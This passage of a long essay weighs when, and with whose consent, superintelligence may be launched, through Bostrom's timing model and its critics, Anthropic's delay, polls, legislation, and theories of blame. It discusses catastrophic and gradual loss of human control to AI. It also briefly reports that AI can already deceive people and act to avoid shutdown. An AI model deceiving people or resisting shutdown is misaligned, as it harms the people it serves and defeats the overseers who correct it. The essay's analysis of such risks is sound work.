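A long wait is most likely to be worthwhile when research reduces the risk at a moderate pace, since fast research makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow research often reduces the risk too little to justify one. In the model, if research achieves nothing, it is best to launch immediately even at a 95 per cent risk. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best wait from the same starting risk is 15.5 years.

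The model's death rate is too high for the next decade or two. An annual rate of 2.5 per cent would mean 200 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion, but the actual figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 per cent. A constant rate that gives the right average lifespan makes too many people die early. With 0.8 per cent in the formula, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 7 per cent, which takes 19 years from a starting risk of 50 per cent. People now alive will die at a faster rate as they age, so on Bostrom's other assumptions the best wait is probably between nine and 19 years.

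The timing of a delay matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up after developers build a machine capable of superintelligence but before they put it to general use, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help with their work. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. In most of his scenarios the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

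He also models a developer who doesn't know how dangerous the system is and tests it periodically. The best plan is then a rule for responding to the results, so the model includes the option value of deciding later. His hypothetical tests can expose a terrible system but can't reliably tell a fairly dangerous one from a safer one. A system with a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe passes each test 80 per cent of the time, and a system with half that risk is only about 1.4 times as likely to pass three in a row.

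### Impatience, caution and the size of the prize

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Economists represent this with a discount rate, which lowers the value of a year the further off it is. At 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years in present terms, while the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching therefore drops from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. In the example with a starting risk of 50 per cent, Bostrom finds that the best wait grows from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

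A higher discount rate instead shortens the wait if life after the launch would be much better, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner. If life would be twice as good, the wait in the same example is 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5 per cent and 5.7 years at 5 per cent.

People may also value extra years less when they already have many. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Bostrom uses a typical figure from health economics, which makes the value of a lifespan proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. Without discounting, 1,400 years are then worth 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. This lowers the threshold only from 97 to 93 per cent. Modestly discounting future years changes the threshold far more.

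Raising the assumed lifespan after superintelligence from 1,400 years to a million shortens the 9.4-year wait only to 9.1 years. When the possible gain is that large, the chance of living to receive it matters most, and waiting improves that chance as long as the risk is above about 20 per cent. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the 1,400 years were arbitrary, and that a million or a billion would have produced "launch immediately" in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the figure somewhat arbitrarily, but the commenter was wrong about its effect.

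### Who gains from hurrying

Averaging over everyone hides a conflict between the old and the young. Suppose a woman of 85 has a 15 per cent chance of dying in the next year. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, then by the formula she should stop waiting once the risk is down to 60 per cent (0.15/0.25), so she would want a launch today at a risk of 50 per cent. A healthy man of 20 already has the death rate that the machine is supposed to give everyone. Unless the machine would improve his life in other ways, he loses nothing by waiting until he starts to age.

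Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. He argues that prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off, favours hurrying because the worse off have less to lose and the old and sick are less able to wait for better odds.

This depends on who counts as worse off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond that is not much of a benefit. The young then have the stronger claim, because a failed launch could stop them from reaching 70. Bostrom rejects this view and suggests that extra years seem worthless only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in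 exchange for excellent health.

The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't settle how to compare their claims with those of the young. Bostrom identifies the worse off by how their lives would go without superintelligence. After a failed launch, though, children would be the worst off, because they would have had the shortest lives. A prioritarian who looks at how people's lives turn out would give that possibility extra weight, which is a reason to wait longer.

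### Why "Astronomical Waste" gives a different answer

In an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued for putting safety far above speed, though he began with what looks like an argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could power 10²⁵ simulated human minds, every century of delay in settling the stars would lose about 10³⁸ lives.

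But galaxies last for billions of years, and people could realistically delay settlement by only years or decades. If the future lasts at least a billion years, one percent of it is at least 10 million years. Bostrom concludes that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He says utilitarians should make reducing that risk priority "number one, two, three and four".

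The two papers disagree because they count different losses during the wait. In the 2026 model, waiting is bad because individual people die. On the impersonal view, their deaths are still bad, but others are born and humanity's future continues. Waiting threatens that future mainly because something else, such as a war or an engineered disease, could destroy humanity before the launch.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, works out when to deploy AGI to give humanity the best chance of survival. His example assumes a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction from other causes and research that removes a tenth of the AI risk each year. The formula from the timing example still applies, with 0.1 per cent in place of the death rate. The table compares his case with the others and adds one in which the only danger besides AI is natural extinction risk, which Ord estimated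 at one in a million a year.

| What people might lose while waiting | Chance of losing it each year | Risk at which to launch | Wait from a starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own lives, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 20% | 9 years |
| Their own lives, at today's death rate | 0.8% | 7% | 19 years |
| Humanity's future, at Binder's rate | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |
| Humanity's future, with natural risks only | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 108 years |

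Even under the most patient assumptions in the table, the recommended wait is about a century. "Astronomical Waste" gives 10 million years as the longest delay worth accepting for one percentage point of safety, but people who learn at the rate assumed here would never need to wait that long. If research were nearly at a standstill, they would need to wait far longer than a century.

Binder points out that most governments and companies care more about their own survival than about humanity's. Suppose a government sees a 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed in a war. It would launch a superintelligence once the risk of AI causing extinction fell to 9 per cent, even though humanity would be better off waiting until the risk fell to 1 per cent. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 15 to 8 per cent could therefore make extinction more likely, because the government would then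 launch when it would otherwise have waited.

In 2003, Bostrom said that someone with a person-affecting view must balance the danger of people dying of old age against the danger of a catastrophe, and that this should lead them to emphasise speed. In his 2026 paper he weighs these two dangers, which is consistent with his earlier position.

Few people hold either view in a pure form. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* rebuilt the model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date moves from eight months away to 11 years away, and the risk at launch drops from about 19 per cent to about 6. These people's life expectancy is still 1,008 years, down from 1,120. Much of the urgency in Bostrom's results therefore disappears for anyone who cares even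 moderately about future generations.

### Häggström's reply and the other objections

The paper shocked Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his views on AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom considers only people now alive, after years of work that helped to found the case for protecting future generations. He calls the passage announcing this restriction a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom answer anyone who objects to the reckless advice by saying that he was only finding out where the person-affecting view leads. Häggström thinks Bostrom is also responsible for choosing what to publish now and what to leave for a future that may never come.

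Bostrom had a similar exchange with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom said that the person-affecting view is not the one he would endorse all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. He sees value in working out one part at a time, as he had done for the impersonal view in earlier papers. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a weaker defence of how he presents the result. As Habryka pointed out, Bostrom endorses the surgery comparison in the paper's conclusion without saying there that it depends on leaving future people out. He does state, however, that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

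Habryka also asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. The 97 per cent threshold means accepting any chance of success above 3 per cent. Suppose a medieval alchemist had an elixir with a 5 per cent chance of giving everyone alive 1,400 years and a 95 per cent chance of killing them all. Under the simple model, he should have used it, and almost certainly nobody would have been born since. Anyone glad that he didn't has some reason to care about more than the people alive when the decision is made.

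Other objections concern what people alive today want. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit wrote that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. A model that counts years of life and their quality leaves most of this out. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting but concern for ageing parents favours hurrying, and that AI could help people understand the world better. He accepted that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he has not written. This is a large omission, because a launch threatens that wish most directly.

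Häggström expects that if you asked an average person to accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a thousand-year life, they would think the question mad. If so, going ahead on the grounds that people would benefit is a kind of paternalism. He also objects that Bostrom uses the surgery comparison but says nothing about consent, which surgeons normally ask for. Bostrom replied to Kulveit that one can study what an operation would do for a patient without claiming the right to decide for her.

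The medical assumptions are also open to doubt. In the model, everyone gets the long lives, but one commenter suggested that only about 3,000 billionaires might get them, which would raise the average person's life expectancy by less than five hours. If one person in ten received the treatment, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the threshold would fall to 77 per cent. If one in a hundred did, the threshold would be 25 per cent.

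Bostrom allows that anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence could justify waiting much longer. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when the AI risk would be minimal and most people now alive could still expect to benefit. A commenter objected that he models safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such treatments are. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, although AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. His reply doesn't answer the objection, because it gives no probability. AI that could produce those treatments without being able to overpower anyone would remove much of the reason for taking the risk.

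Other commenters observed that death is not the worst possible result. A machine able to keep people healthy for centuries could also keep them alive in servitude. If a failed launch meant 1,400 years of life as bad as the 1,400 years after a successful launch would be good, the threshold would fall from 97 per cent to 49 per cent, even for someone who counted only people now alive.

Bostrom says in a footnote that his probability of doom can also represent the expected share of people who die. A commenter objected that the simple model therefore treats a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone the same as certainly killing 97 per cent of people to give the rest long lives. Hardly anyone would accept the second, and the first seems worse because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

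Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that it would be highly misleading to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable on that basis. He added that killing people may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results are the same. That distinction might help defend a government that declines to ban superintelligence, but it is much less help to the company that launches one, because the company is acting rather than allowing something to happen.

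### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

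In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Suppose that it also postpones a successful superintelligence by three days. About 510,000 people die in three days, which is one in 16,000 of everyone alive. If the superintelligence would have saved all of them, the delay is justified on the person-affecting view when it lowers the chance of universal death by more than one in 16,000. The required reduction is smaller in practice, because no machine would end all deaths on its first day and some launches would fail anyway. Even a six-week postponement would need to lower the risk by only about one in 1,100. On the impersonal view, using the exchange rate from "Astronomical Waste", a reduction of about one in 120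 billion would justify a three-day delay.

Anthropic's decision resembles a kind of pause that Bostrom finds relatively attractive, in which a leading developer gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no regulator or enforcement, and it is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. Bostrom warns that competition limits these pauses, since the leading developer may be only a few months ahead. Waiting too long could also let a less careful company take the lead.

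The timing fits Bostrom's advice less well. He expects researchers to learn most once they have the new system, but Anthropic is pausing before it trains one. That makes sense for security, because a company needs protections against theft in place before the model exists. For alignment, researchers may learn more per day during the 14-day wait after each new model than during the six weeks before it.

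The delay does little harm because it postpones dangerous capabilities only slightly, but for the same reason it gives the rest of the world very little extra time to prepare. If the risk were 20 per cent and research everywhere removed a tenth of it each year, three more days would lower it by about one in 6,000. That is enough to justify the delay even for someone who counts only people now alive. But at today's death rate, the same person should want about ten more years of research before a launch.

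## Deciding whose agreement is needed

Suppose a financial adviser secretly stakes a client's savings on a bet with a 99 per cent chance of doubling them. He wins and hands her the money. Most people would still say he had no right to make the bet, even though it was a good one and she is richer.

One reason is that he might not know what the money means to her. If she needs it for an operation next month, losing it would hurt her far more than doubling it would help. But even an adviser who knew all that and calculated correctly would have made a decision that belonged to her. Similarly, a developer who shows that a release would raise average life expectancy has partly answered the complaint about not knowing what is at stake for each person, but hasn't answered the complaint that the decision belongs to them. Häggström points out that the taxi driver who wanted to jump the opening bridge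 at least asked his passengers, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the 8 billion people whose lives he may be risking.

People impose small risks on strangers without asking, for example when they drive to work. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, has suggested that this is acceptable if the risk belongs to a fair system that also benefits the person exposed to it. Other people's cars put a pedestrian in some danger, but she may drive too, and lorries bring her food. With superintelligence, a handful of companies create the risk for everyone, and nobody has yet guaranteed the rest of the world a share of the benefits.

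### Why a veto for everyone fails

Doctors deal with this problem by explaining an operation and letting the patient refuse it. Häggström describes a dilemma, taken from Hansson, that arises when this practice is extended to large engineering projects. If every affected person has a veto, hardly any project can go ahead. If they don't, it is misleading to call the arrangement informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

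If each of 8 billion people independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing a project, the chance that nobody refused would be about one in 3,000. Häggström expects that giving everyone a veto would halt technological progress. It would also favour inaction, because one healthy person could block a cure that millions of dying people wanted, and they could not veto her refusal.

Häggström thinks the closest comparison in the literature may be geoengineering, which Pak-Hang Wong discussed in 2016. A government might try to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This could protect an island from rising seas but disturb the monsoon that a farmer in India relies on. Neither the islanders nor the farmer could opt out, because they share the same atmosphere.

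A superintelligence would be harder to justify in one respect, because people who dislike what it does might have no way to stop it. The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, so anyone unhappy with the results of the spraying can demand that it stop, although stopping suddenly would cause rapid warming.

Häggström concludes that individual consent is the wrong standard for projects on this scale, but the companies still need democratically legitimate consent from the whole population. He would require this consent even for a superintelligence that killed nobody, because it would probably transform every part of society.

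### Consent people would give, and consent through elections

A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would have agreed, but only because the patient can't answer and the operation can't wait. Someone could defend releasing a superintelligence in the same way, by arguing that people would accept the risk if they understood it. But most of the people it would endanger could answer if asked. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. What people would agree to may be evidence about their interests, but it doesn't show that they authorised anything. Their answer would also depend on who informed them, since MIRI and OpenAI would describe the risk very differently.

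Democratic authorisation relies on what real people decide, though it lets a majority decide for everyone. Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters are well informed about it, but in August 2025 he saw neither. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that data centres have since become prominent in American politics, but people who vote against a data centre are not deciding whether to create superintelligence.

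O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that the companies' warnings help them keep control of the decision. By talking about hypothetical catastrophes, the argument goes, the people building these systems present themselves as humanity's "reluctant guardians", a role that requires huge investment, little regulation and concentrated authority. O'Sullivan is right that creating a danger doesn't entitle anyone to manage it. But a warning can benefit a company and still be true, and many of the people who take these warnings most seriously want governments to stop the companies.

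It is also unclear which electorate should decide. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, and it isn't obvious that a majority of them can accept a risk on behalf of Nigerians. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an executive council that would start with only the United States and China, because no agreement could work without them and a small council could adapt quickly, though more countries could join later. Two governments that represent about a fifth of humanity might reasonably lead an effort to stop a race to build superintelligence, but they would have a much weaker claim to authorise its release, since most of the people at risk would have no voice on the council.

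Even if 60 per cent of the world's people voted to create a superintelligence, that would not settle whether they would be right to risk the lives of the other 40 per cent.

### Prospects beforehand and losses afterwards

Contractualists consider everyone's objections but give no one a veto, because unreasonable objections don't count. But when an act is risky, they have to decide whether to judge a person's complaint by the risk she faced or by what happened to her.

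Suppose a superintelligence would give everyone a treatment that adds ten healthy years to their lives but kills one person in 1,000 at random. If each person has 40 years left, the average change in each person's lifespan is:

0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 40 ≈ 9.95 years

If we judge by people's prospects beforehand, everyone gains and nobody has grounds to object. But afterwards, 8 million people will have lost 40 years each, while without the treatment nobody would have missed out on more than 10 years. If contractualists compare the largest individual losses, they should reject the principle that allows the treatment.

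In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick defends judging a risk by each person's prospects beforehand. He argues that we can justify a vaccine to every child if it gives each of them the best prospects, even though we know it will fail some of them. T. M. Scanlon took the other approach in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holding that a low probability of harm doesn't weaken the complaint of the person harmed, but does affect how much care others must take to avoid harming her. He later moved towards the view Frick defends. One difficulty for his original position is that it seems to rule out air travel, because flying will almost certainly kill somebody, and that person loses far more than anyone would lose by taking the train.

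Now suppose the machine has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone, instead of being certain to kill one person in 1,000. Each person's prospects are the same as before, so Frick's approach still allows it. But there is now a 99.9 per cent chance that nobody will lose anything. Some contractualists who look at losses afterwards discount a complaint by the chance that anyone will have it. A complaint of 40 years then counts as only 0.04 years, far less than the ten years at stake on the other side. These contractualists would therefore forbid the treatment that kills 8 million people but allow the gamble with everyone's life. That is hard to accept, since the expected number of deaths is the same and only the gamble could end humanity.

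Taken alone, Frick's approach would accept even the high risks in Bostrom's lifespan model for people whose life expectancy rises. But it requires a gain for each person, not just on average. If some people know in advance that their country will never receive the treatment, they face the risk of death for nothing and can object. It also matters whose estimate of the risk is right. If the risk is 20 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the same gamble offers no average gain (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0). If people have good evidence for the higher figure, a developer can't justify a release to them by citing its own lower one.

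### What the public has said

The most detailed poll on building superintelligence is *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which Bryson Gillette conducted for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Respondents read a definition of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

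A year later, the same firm polled voters and defined superintelligent AI as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, both from the autumn of 2026, asked about AI more generally.

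| Poll | People asked | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How developers should proceed with superhuman AI | 30% never build it; 34% only after confirming that it is safe and controllable; 16% through normal business processes or as quickly as possible |
| Bryson Gillette, late September 2026, from Mousicos | 1,000 registered US voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% opposed |
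| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026 | US adults | What American AI companies should do | 30% stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety; 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, published 8 October 2026, from Ortutay and Sanders | US adults | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow |

The questions and the groups differ between the first two rows, so the fall from 64 per cent to 58 per cent doesn't show that opposition has weakened. The 64 per cent also includes people who might accept superintelligence later. Half of the respondents could accept it once developers had shown it to be safe, counting the 34 per cent who want confirmation of safety first and the 16 per cent who would go ahead under present conditions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found in September 2026 that Americans want to slow AI development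 but not stop it.

Better information might not make people more willing to agree. In the 2025 survey, 79 per cent of those who knew most about current AI considered possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of those who knew least. But respondents earned points on the knowledge test for recognising that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so worried people may have scored higher partly because they were worried. On the other hand, 52 per cent of people working in AI and machine learning, who are familiar with the industry, supported unrestricted development.

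Some people may also reject what the companies would consider a success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) discusses a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 Americans, who did not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. It also describes an interview with Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, who expects AI to make nearly everyone permanently unemployable. Asked about the anger this would cause, he said, "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people."

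A good poll can disprove a developer's claim that the public supports its plans. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so those leaders can hardly claim that people have left the decision to them. But a favourable poll would not amount to consent, because respondents speak only for themselves and nobody tells them that their answers will authorise anything. If 95 per cent of humanity agreed to a release, 400 million people would still not have agreed. All these polls also leave out the 96 per cent of people who live outside the United States.

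### The 2025 Statement and the Sanders–Casar bill

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and most scientists agree that developers can do it safely and keep control. Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and five Nobel laureates signed, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. More than 71,000 people have signed, but because they chose to do so, the number is weak evidence of what the public as a whole thinks.

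The two conditions address different questions. Scientists can judge whether a system is safe, but they have no special authority to decide whether people should want it. Public buy-in is a weaker requirement than individual consent, so it avoids Hansson's dilemma, but the Statement doesn't specify how much support counts as strong, which public has to give it or who would declare that the conditions had been met. A government could settle these points with a referendum and a high threshold, such as two-thirds of voters. Even without such details, the Statement puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove that the public objects.

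Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a stricter proposal on 23 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban. Unlike the Statement, it sets no condition for lifting the ban, though a later Congress could repeal it.

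Its definition covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. This is broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, so someone could support a ban on superintelligence but not this one. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for the proposal nearly two weeks before its sponsors unveiled it, when few voters could have known the details.

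The bill has not become law. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) wrote that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. President Trump has also opposed slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage.

An elected government's choice not to forbid a company's work gives the company legal permission, but it is weak evidence of democratic consent. Congress has never voted to accept a risk of extinction, and Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 per cent of adults disapprove of how Trump is handling AI.

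### Children, future people and aliens

A release would endanger more than 2 billion children. Parents can agree to an operation for a child, but only for the child's benefit, so they can't risk her life for a cure for their own ageing. Even at the death rate Bostrom uses for a healthy 20-year-old, a healthy child has only about a 0.7 per cent chance of dying in the next ten years. If ten years of research would cut the risk from a release by more than 0.7 percentage points, a guardian concerned only with the child's survival should wait. The guardian of a child with a fatal disease might reasonably decide differently.

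Future people can't appoint anyone to speak for them, but governments can, and Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016. Contractualists disagree about whether people who may never exist can have complaints. But any who do exist will probably want some control over how they live. Unlike a nuclear power station, which they could close, a superintelligence they couldn't switch off would leave them no way to withdraw an agreement made on their behalf.

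Extraterrestrial civilisations would be even harder to consult. Nobody knows whether they exist or where they are, and a question sent to Andromeda could not be answered for 5 million years. They would probably not consent to a machine from Earth taking their planets apart. A developer who can't ask them could still refuse to build anything likely to launch probes before people had worked out how to avoid inhabited worlds.

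### Bostrom's cosmic host

Some of these civilisations might be far more powerful than any superintelligence built on Earth. In a draft paper, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) uses the term "cosmic host" for the beings whose preferences dominate the cosmos as a whole. They might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, the makers of a simulation that we live in, or a god. He thinks a host probably exists, because there are several ways it could. For example, the universe may be infinite, in which case it should contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

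The members of the host might share certain norms, because advanced societies might converge on similar values or cooperate, perhaps by predicting each other's choices without ever making contact. Bostrom argues that humans would then have reason to respect those norms. Doing so might be prudent, since the host could treat us according to how we behave. It might also be morally right, just as a passenger in a train's sleeping compartment may have a duty to leave the window open if everyone else wants it open, even if he is strong enough to overrule them. And beings who know far more than we do about everything else may also know more about morality.

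Bostrom infers that any superintelligence we build should be a "good cosmic citizen", which respects the host's norms and cooperates with others. He adds that the host may want us to build one, because a superintelligence might work out those norms and act on them, while humans don't know them and can do very little beyond Earth's surface. If it were fully aligned with the host and concluded that the host would rather it didn't exist, it would shut itself down. Bostrom therefore thinks the host would dislike delays that make it much more likely that we never build a superintelligence. He is less worried about short pauses that end by themselves, and he allows that the host may prefer us to solve alignment first.

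All of this is extremely speculative. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique on LessWrong, sets out five assumptions, each of which depends on those before it. Advanced beings must be rational in some useful sense, be able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about the cosmos. Some of those preferences must give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is 33 per cent, and at 50 per cent each it is 3 per cent.

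The critique also argues that a rule is domination, not a norm, if it holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort. Obeying such a rule may be prudent without being a moral duty. Humility towards the host gives little guidance if nobody knows what it wants, and we don't know whether advanced civilisations would want to influence anyone. They might hide from each other, or lie dormant for billions of years until a colder universe makes computing more efficient.

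The argument supports caution about what kind of machine to build better than it supports building one at all. Civilisations with very different values would all have reason to oppose a machine that seized everything within reach, and Bostrom accepts that the host might not want a quarrelsome superintelligence. But even if the host wanted us to build a superintelligence, its wishes couldn't replace the agreement of the people at risk. The passengers in Bostrom's example have a say about the window because they all have to sleep beside it. The wishes of passengers in another carriage would not make it acceptable to gamble with the lives of everyone in this one.

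## Assigning blame and testing whether the idea of wrongdoing still fits

People learn what blame is from small cases such as theft, lying and broken promises. Some philosophers think that ideas learned this way no longer apply when an act affects the whole planet. If they are right, a company could cause the worst event in history without clearly having done anything wrong.

### Jamieson's bicycles

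The philosopher Dale Jamieson developed this worry about climate change. In a paradigm moral problem, according to Jamieson and Glantz (2006), in *The Moral and Political Challenges of Climate Change*, one individual intentionally harms another, everyone can tell who did what to whom, and the two are close together in time and space. Jack intentionally stealing Jill's bicycle is a case of this kind. Jamieson then changes the story in several ways:

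- Strangers acting independently each take one part of Jill's bicycle, so there is no single thief.
- Jack takes one part from each of a large number of bicycles, so Jill is only one victim among many.
- Jack orders a used bicycle from a shop, which starts a chain of events that costs Jill hers on another continent. He never meant to harm her.
- Jack uses up materials that bicycle makers need, and Jill, who lives centuries later, can never have a bicycle.
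- Jack and many strangers, acting independently, start a chain of events that prevents many future people in another part of the world from ever having bicycles.

The last story combines all the changes. Some people have still harmed others, but it is hard to say who the culprits and victims are or how one person's act led to another's loss. Jamieson thinks climate change has the same structure, which helps explain why many people don't feel it is an urgent moral problem.

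In *Climate Change, Responsibility, and Justice* (2010), Jamieson went further and claimed that we would have to revise some central moral concepts before we could see climate change as clearly involving wrongs. *Climate Change and Common-Sense Moral Responsibility* replies that debates like this often oversimplify common-sense morality. The bicycle stories seem to show more about how people react than about what is wrong. A factory owner who poisons a river may feel less guilty if his victims live a thousand miles downstream, but the distance doesn't excuse him.

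### Anders and Jonas on acts too large to imagine

Writing about the atomic bomb in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), the German philosopher Günther Anders argued that people can now make things whose effects they can't imagine, a mismatch he called the Promethean gap. People can kill thousands, he wrote, but can imagine perhaps ten dead and mourn or regret only one. Someone about to do something far worse than murder may therefore never feel the horror that normally stops a murderer.

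Anders later exchanged letters with Claude Eatherly, the American pilot who had flown ahead to Hiroshima and reported on the weather. Eatherly dropped no bomb and did a routine job, but his report helped the crew behind him choose their target. An engineer who improves one part of an AI system may be in a similar position, and so may an executive who gives an interviewer a figure for the chance that everyone will die and then goes back to work. Neither has to be evil, but Anders didn't think this excused anyone. He thought people had a duty to stretch their imagination until they could grasp what they were doing.

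Hans Jonas, whose ban on gambling with humanity resembles Schell's, argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that modern technology called for a new ethics. He thought older moral rules dealt with people who shared a time and a place because nobody could do much to anyone else. Modern technology can affect distant people and future generations, so he proposed a new rule that people should act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He allowed people to risk their own lives but not the existence of humanity. When the stakes are that high, Jonas wanted people to give the gloomy forecast more weight than the hopeful one. He was also readier to excuse great risks taken to escape a terrible future than those taken to reach a wonderful one.

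Jonas would therefore not be persuaded by a developer who promised to end ageing. He would find it harder to answer one who said that humanity would destroy itself without superintelligence, because his ban, like Schell's, gives little guidance when every option puts humanity at risk. We also probably don't need a new ethics to condemn a gamble with 8 billion living people, since the old rule against endangering your neighbours already covers them. Jonas adds most when the only people at risk are not yet born.

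### Which difficulties apply to superintelligence

Releasing a superintelligence is much more like the theft of Jill's bicycle than climate change is, as the table shows.

| Feature of an ordinary wrong | Climate change | Releasing a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable culprits | Billions of people | A few companies with well-known leaders, and their staff and backers |
| Intention to harm | Almost never | Almost never, though the leaders have discussed the danger in public |
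| Identifiable victims | Mostly people not yet born | Everyone alive, and perhaps later generations and aliens |
| Clear link from act to harm | No, since each emission passes through the whole climate system | Yes, if one release is enough, though thousands of people may have contributed to it |
| Closeness in time and space | Often centuries and continents apart | Perhaps months or years for people on Earth, but up to billions of years for other galaxies |

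The causal link makes the biggest difference. *Responsibility and Climate Change* (Jamieson 2015) describes a case in which each of us tosses an invisible bit of something into a blender and a man drinks the mixture. It is hard to feel responsible for the chalky taste. A Sunday drive contributes to a storm in much the same way, through so many processes that nobody will ever know whether it mattered. The contribution of an executive who approves a release is much easier to trace.

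Jamieson also discusses Derek Parfit's idea that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He finds this convincing mainly for small groups whose members think of themselves as acting together. Climate polluters aren't such a group, but an AI company is, because its staff share a purpose, an employer and usually a building. Unlike most drivers, then, they can't excuse themselves on the grounds that they aren't acting together.

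Our ordinary idea of wrongdoing allows us to blame a drunk driver who hits someone, even though he didn't intend to. The creators of a superintelligence could likewise be blamed for harm they didn't intend.

The bicycle stories would fit better if people lost control of the world gradually. Suppose that over twenty years, without any single system seizing power, millions of firms, offices and households hand their decisions to machines because the machines do the work better, and eventually people can't take those decisions back. No single release would have caused the loss of control, and nobody would have done much more than anyone else to bring it about, much as in Jamieson's last story. Blame would mostly have to fall on those who could have set limits for everyone and failed to.

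### Whether developers are reckless

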